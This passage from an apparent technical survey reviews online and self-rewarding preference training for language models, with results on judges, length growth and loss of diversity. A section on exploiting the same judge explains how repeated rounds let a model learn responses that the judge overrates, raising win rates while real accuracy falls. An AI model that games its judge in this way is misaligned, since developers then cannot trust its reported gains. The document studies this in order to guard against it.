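Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, compared the two sources of responses on different kinds of task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct either on pairs from UltraFeedback or on the same number of pairs sampled from the model itself, and labelled both sets with the same reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained on its own responses scored higher than the one trained on UltraFeedback by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points on coding, but lower by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations.

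This makes sense because a mathematics or coding mistake has a fairly clear correction, which sometimes appears among the model's own samples. Creative writing has many good answers, and other models can supply styles that the model in training rarely produces.

Overall, the two sources did about equally well, and a mixture did better than either:

| Model | UltraFeedback responses | Own responses | Equal mixture |
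|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |

The mixture used the same number of pairs, so the gain did not come from a larger dataset. All the model's own responses came from its starting version, so this experiment tests whether the source of the responses matters, but not whether collecting new ones from updated versions of the model helps.

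New rejected responses may not help much by themselves. Pan and colleagues studied a setup in which the chosen responses stay fixed, while the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, the weight $\sigma(-u)$ stays close to one half, and the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_c}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_r\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

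The second average is zero. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Only the chosen responses still contribute to the gradient, and their term is the SFT gradient times a constant. A more exact version also penalizes moving away from the reference model.

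Pan and colleagues' experiments with the Tülu 3 SFT model were consistent with this result. With UltraFeedback's best responses as the chosen ones, online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and further SFT scored 35.8. With a second dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

A model's random samples include good responses as well as bad ones, so if training discourages all of them equally, the updates cancel out on average. The judge has to pick out the worse samples before the model can learn from them what to avoid. In the loop at the start of this section, the judge does this by comparing several responses from the same model.

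Selected mistakes from the model may still work poorly when the chosen responses come from another source. On MATH problems, *3D-Properties* (2024) found that pairing the dataset's solution with a wrong answer from the model was harmful. Pairs in which the model had written both responses gave the best results of the four combinations tested.

Adding a small share of the model's own responses to existing data can also help, more so when the chosen responses in that data are good. When Pan and colleagues made 10 percent of their data on-policy, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen responses and from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Increasing the share to 20 percent did not help further.

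A weak model may not write enough good responses to learn from. In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a Mistral 7B model that had only been through SFT. In each of four rounds, the model wrote five responses per prompt, and a small reward model picked the best and worst. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 6.6 to 11.6, whereas training once on UltraFeedback's pairs raised it to 21.5. This agrees with the result for Zephyr, also a Mistral 7B model.

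### Can the judge still tell the responses apart?

A model's own responses tend to be close in quality, and they may become even harder to tell apart as the model improves.

Guo and colleagues tested judges of three sizes on the summarization task. The model in training wrote new responses each time, and Gemini Pro evaluated the results:

| Judge | Win rate against SFT model | Win rate against offline DPO |
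|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, same size as the model in training | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% |

Training on new responses labelled by either of the two smaller judges improved the SFT model, but not enough to beat training on older responses with human labels. The online method's success therefore depended on a strong judge as well as new responses. Human raters were less harsh on the smallest judge's model, rating its quality 3.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO.

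A judge weaker than the model being trained can still be good enough for some tasks. When PaLM 2-XS judged PaLM 2-S during training, the online model beat offline DPO on helpful dialogue 59.4 percent of the time. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, it won 89.3 percent of the time.

A judge trained on an older dataset may also have to label new responses unlike those it was trained on. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a weak model to label pairs and estimate its confidence in each label. Training worked better on existing responses than on new ones. The new responses' embeddings differed from those of the existing chosen and rejected responses, and the weak model was poor at telling the new responses apart.

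Guo and colleagues also found that a fixed reward model worked less well than a large language model as judge. When the reward model labelled responses during DPO, the resulting model won less than 30 percent of comparisons with the one trained on PaLM 2-L's labels. They suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the responses changed, though it may have been a weaker judge from the start.

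### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model being trained as its own judge. They reasoned that a fixed judge limits how far a model can improve, whereas a model that gets better at judging could give itself better labels in the next round.

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B and trained it with SFT on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had an earlier model score responses that people had already ranked, and kept its written reasoning and scores only when the scores matched the human ranking. The method still relied on some human judgments, though far fewer than the million comparisons used for Llama 2.

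Each later round worked as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the original ones.
2. The model in training wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every response out of 5 for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times, and the average became the final score.
4. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Ties were left out.
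5. DPO on these pairs produced the model for the next round.

AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, without a correction for length, rose in every round:

| Model | New preference pairs | Win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | – | 9.9% | – |
| First DPO round | 3,964 | 15.4% | +5.4 |
| Second DPO round | 6,942 | 20.4% | +5.1 |
| Third DPO round | Not reported | 23.0% | +2.5 |

In direct comparisons, the model from the second DPO round beat the previous version 47.7 percent of the time and lost 12.5 percent. GPT-4 judged both tests. The model also became better at judging responses, which supports the main idea. But the second round used almost twice as many pairs as the first, so it is unclear how much the better judging contributed to the gain.

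The gains shrank in the third DPO round, and Yuan and colleagues expected them to level off. Improvements were also small in mathematics and logical reasoning, probably because a model that cannot solve a problem often struggles to recognise the correct solution.

### Self-rewarding with smaller models

Smaller models may not judge well enough for this method. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried it with Mistral 7B and found that the model gave about 80 percent of its responses the same score, 4 out of 5. If scores were independent, all four responses would receive a 4 for about 41 percent of prompts, and those prompts would produce no pair. Even when the scores differ, they may not measure quality very accurately, because the judge uses so little of its scale.

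Xu and colleagues created preference pairs without judging any responses. They prompted the model to write one response worth 10 out of 10 and another worth a lower score, then marked the first as chosen. They raised the target score for the rejected response from 3 in the first round to 5 in the second and 9 in the third, which made the responses in each pair harder to tell apart. Their best model scored 34.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0 with length correction. It had trained on a labelled preference dataset before these rounds, so the method did not entirely replace outside feedback.

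However, Dong and colleagues did get self-rewarding to work with Mistral 7B. They gave the model much more preparation, including 18,000 responses from GPT-4 Turbo and additional training examples for judging. They also tested their own method, SynPO, which replaces the judge's main role with a model that rewrites responses:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
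| Self-rewarding | 19.5 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| SynPO | 13.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 34.0 |

These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 scores. SynPO trains a copy of the starting model to turn the current model's responses into GPT-4 Turbo's responses to the same prompts. This copy then improves the current model's responses to about 50,000 new prompts each round. The improved response is used as the chosen one and the starting model's response as the rejected one. A small scoring model filters out pairs whose responses are too similar in quality.

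The rejected responses are old by the later rounds, but they are still on-policy for the model being trained because each round restarts from the starting model. SynPO's advantage over self-rewarding may also come from its more direct use of GPT-4 Turbo's text, which the improver learns to imitate.

Another approach is to keep the judge separate from the model being trained. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anyprefer* that a self-rewarding model can amplify its own biases because it judges its own responses. If it has learned a false claim, for example, it may both repeat the claim and reward it. In their method, GPT-4o judges the responses with the help of web search and a reward model. The method then regenerates low-quality pairs using revised prompts.

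The reported improvement with Llama 2 7B Chat averages 18.55 percent across five language datasets. GPT-4o is also far stronger than Llama 2 7B, so this result does not show how much of the benefit came from separating the two roles.

### Responses get longer

The effect of a judge's preference for longer responses can grow over several rounds. If the model learns to write longer responses, the next round's samples will be longer, and the judge may again choose the longest.

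In the two-round experiment by Sun and colleagues, Llama's average response on AlpacaEval grew from 1,924 characters to 2,014 after one round on its own responses and 2,473 after two. The second round raised its win rate by 16.1 points without a length correction and by 10.5 points, about a third less, with one.

Length did not explain all of the improvement from online feedback, however. Guo and colleagues found that their online model also wrote much longer responses, but human raters still preferred its summaries to other models' summaries of similar length.

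One remedy is to change the judge's instructions. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer responses that were helpful and short, or helpful and very short, average length and quality both fell:

| Judge's instruction | Average length | Human quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | About 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | About 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | About 40 tokens | 3.26 |

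The SFT model scored 3.19, so even the shortest responses were slightly better than before training. A developer can use this method to control length without retraining a reward model, but has to decide how much detail to give up.

Lanchantin and colleagues instead saved several versions during training and selected one using rewards adjusted for length. This avoids choosing a version just because its responses are longer, though it does not stop responses from growing during training. They also mention penalising length in the loss and using a less biased reward model, but did not test either.

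In mathematics, some runs instead suddenly began producing very short responses, and their performance fell. This happened more often when the reference model stayed fixed and training was fast. Updating the reference model reduced the risk but, by the earlier formula, this also lets the trained model move further from its starting point.

### Responses become too similar

A model's responses can also become less varied as it trains. Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy, which falls as a model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens. In mathematics, entropy fell substantially in every run that updated the generator. They could not tell whether it also fell in the offline run, because there they measured it on responses from the starting model.

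Less variety leaves fewer useful pairs. In mathematics, a pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance of getting both kinds among $n$ independent responses is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

If a model answers a problem eight times, the chance of getting at least one correct and one incorrect answer is 99 percent for a problem it solves half the time, 57 percent for one it solves 90 percent of the time, and 15 percent for one it solves 98 percent of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their mathematics prompts in each batch because the answers were all correct or all incorrect.

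One attempt to reward higher entropy directly could not keep it stable throughout training. A more obvious remedy is to add new prompts that the model solves only some of the time. Mixing in responses from other models can also restore variety, as in Li and Khashabi's experiments.

Choosing pairs more carefully may not be worth the extra time. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with a method that first picks prompts on which the model is uncertain, then picks response pairs that the model already scores very differently. This method took about 20 times as long per update and did not give consistently higher win rates. It prevented some severe failures with Gemma 2B, the weakest model in several of the tests, but made less difference with stronger models. The experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and tested only one alternative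 to random selection.

### Exploiting the same judge repeatedly

Repeated rounds give a model more opportunities to find responses that the judge overrates. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the judge's reward for one is 0.1 too high. Under the earlier formula with $\beta = 0.1$, one round multiplies that response's odds relative to the other by about 2.7. If the reference model is updated each round, four rounds multiply them by about 55.

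Oh and colleagues used a small judge based on DeBERTa, an older language model, to label responses. According to that judge, the trained model often won more than 90 percent of comparisons with the SFT model. But its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks sometimes fell by more than 10 percentage points, and some of the responses had visibly collapsed. A high win rate from the judge used in training therefore did not prove that the model had improved.

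With Skywork-Reward-V2, a stronger reward model, win rates were only about 50 to 60 percent, and the balance between win rate and benchmark accuracy was less extreme. A stronger judge reduces the risk, but the developer still needs tests that do not depend on the judge.

Training with even a good reward model can make a model worse at tasks the reward model does not measure well. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on WildChat prompts with a reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose but the MATH-500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together, with a program checking the mathematics answers, gave a MATH-500 score of 57.3 and kept the gains in chat. This is good evidence for using different kinds of feedback when a project covers different kinds of task.

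A developer can also update the judge, as Meta did for Llama 2. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) compared a judge trained as part of the process with PairRM, a fixed reward model with 0.4 billion parameters. Over three rounds, the trained judge gave competitive results, but PairRM took less compute to use. Updating a judge makes sense if it has become unreliable on new responses, but it requires trustworthy new labels. Without them, the update may only reinforce the judge's old mistakes.

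Another possible improvement is to keep more information from the judge. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the judge's numerical scores to weight responses during SFT, instead of reducing each comparison to a winner and a loser. The paper reports better results than online AI feedback with pairwise labels, and higher agreement between AI scores and human judgments. However, more detailed scores do not correct a systematic bias in the judge.

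It is useful to test the model after every round with an unrelated judge and questions with known answers, because later rounds do not always improve it. In SynPO, Mistral 7B's Arena-Hard score rose from 9.8 in the first round to 24.1 in the third, then fell to 22.8 in the fourth while its AlpacaEval score kept rising.

### Preference pairs for conversations

The number of collection rounds is independent of the number of turns in a conversation. A project can collect preferences on single-turn prompts over several rounds, or on multi-turn conversations in a single round. In Olmo 3 Instruct's 10,000 multi-turn pairs, the two conversations in each pair differ only in the last response.

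For example, a user might ask why ice floats, receive a correct answer, and then ask whether other substances behave the same way. The chosen response could say that most substances become denser when they freeze, so their solids sink. The rejected response could say that all solids float.

When both versions have identical earlier turns, DPO can use the shared conversation as the prompt and compare only the two final responses. Identical earlier turns also ensure that the user's last message makes sense in both versions.

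Pairs that differ only in the last response do not directly teach the model to avoid an early mistake that causes trouble later. For example, the model might guess what a vague request means instead of asking, and the user might have to correct it two messages later. Such a pair can teach the model to recover from the wrong guess, but teaching it to ask would require a pair that differs at the earlier turn.

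If a developer collects multi-turn data over several rounds but regenerates only the final response, the earlier answers may still come from an older model. The current model then trains on conversations it might never have produced. To update them fully, the developer has to generate the whole conversation again, including user messages that respond to the new answers.
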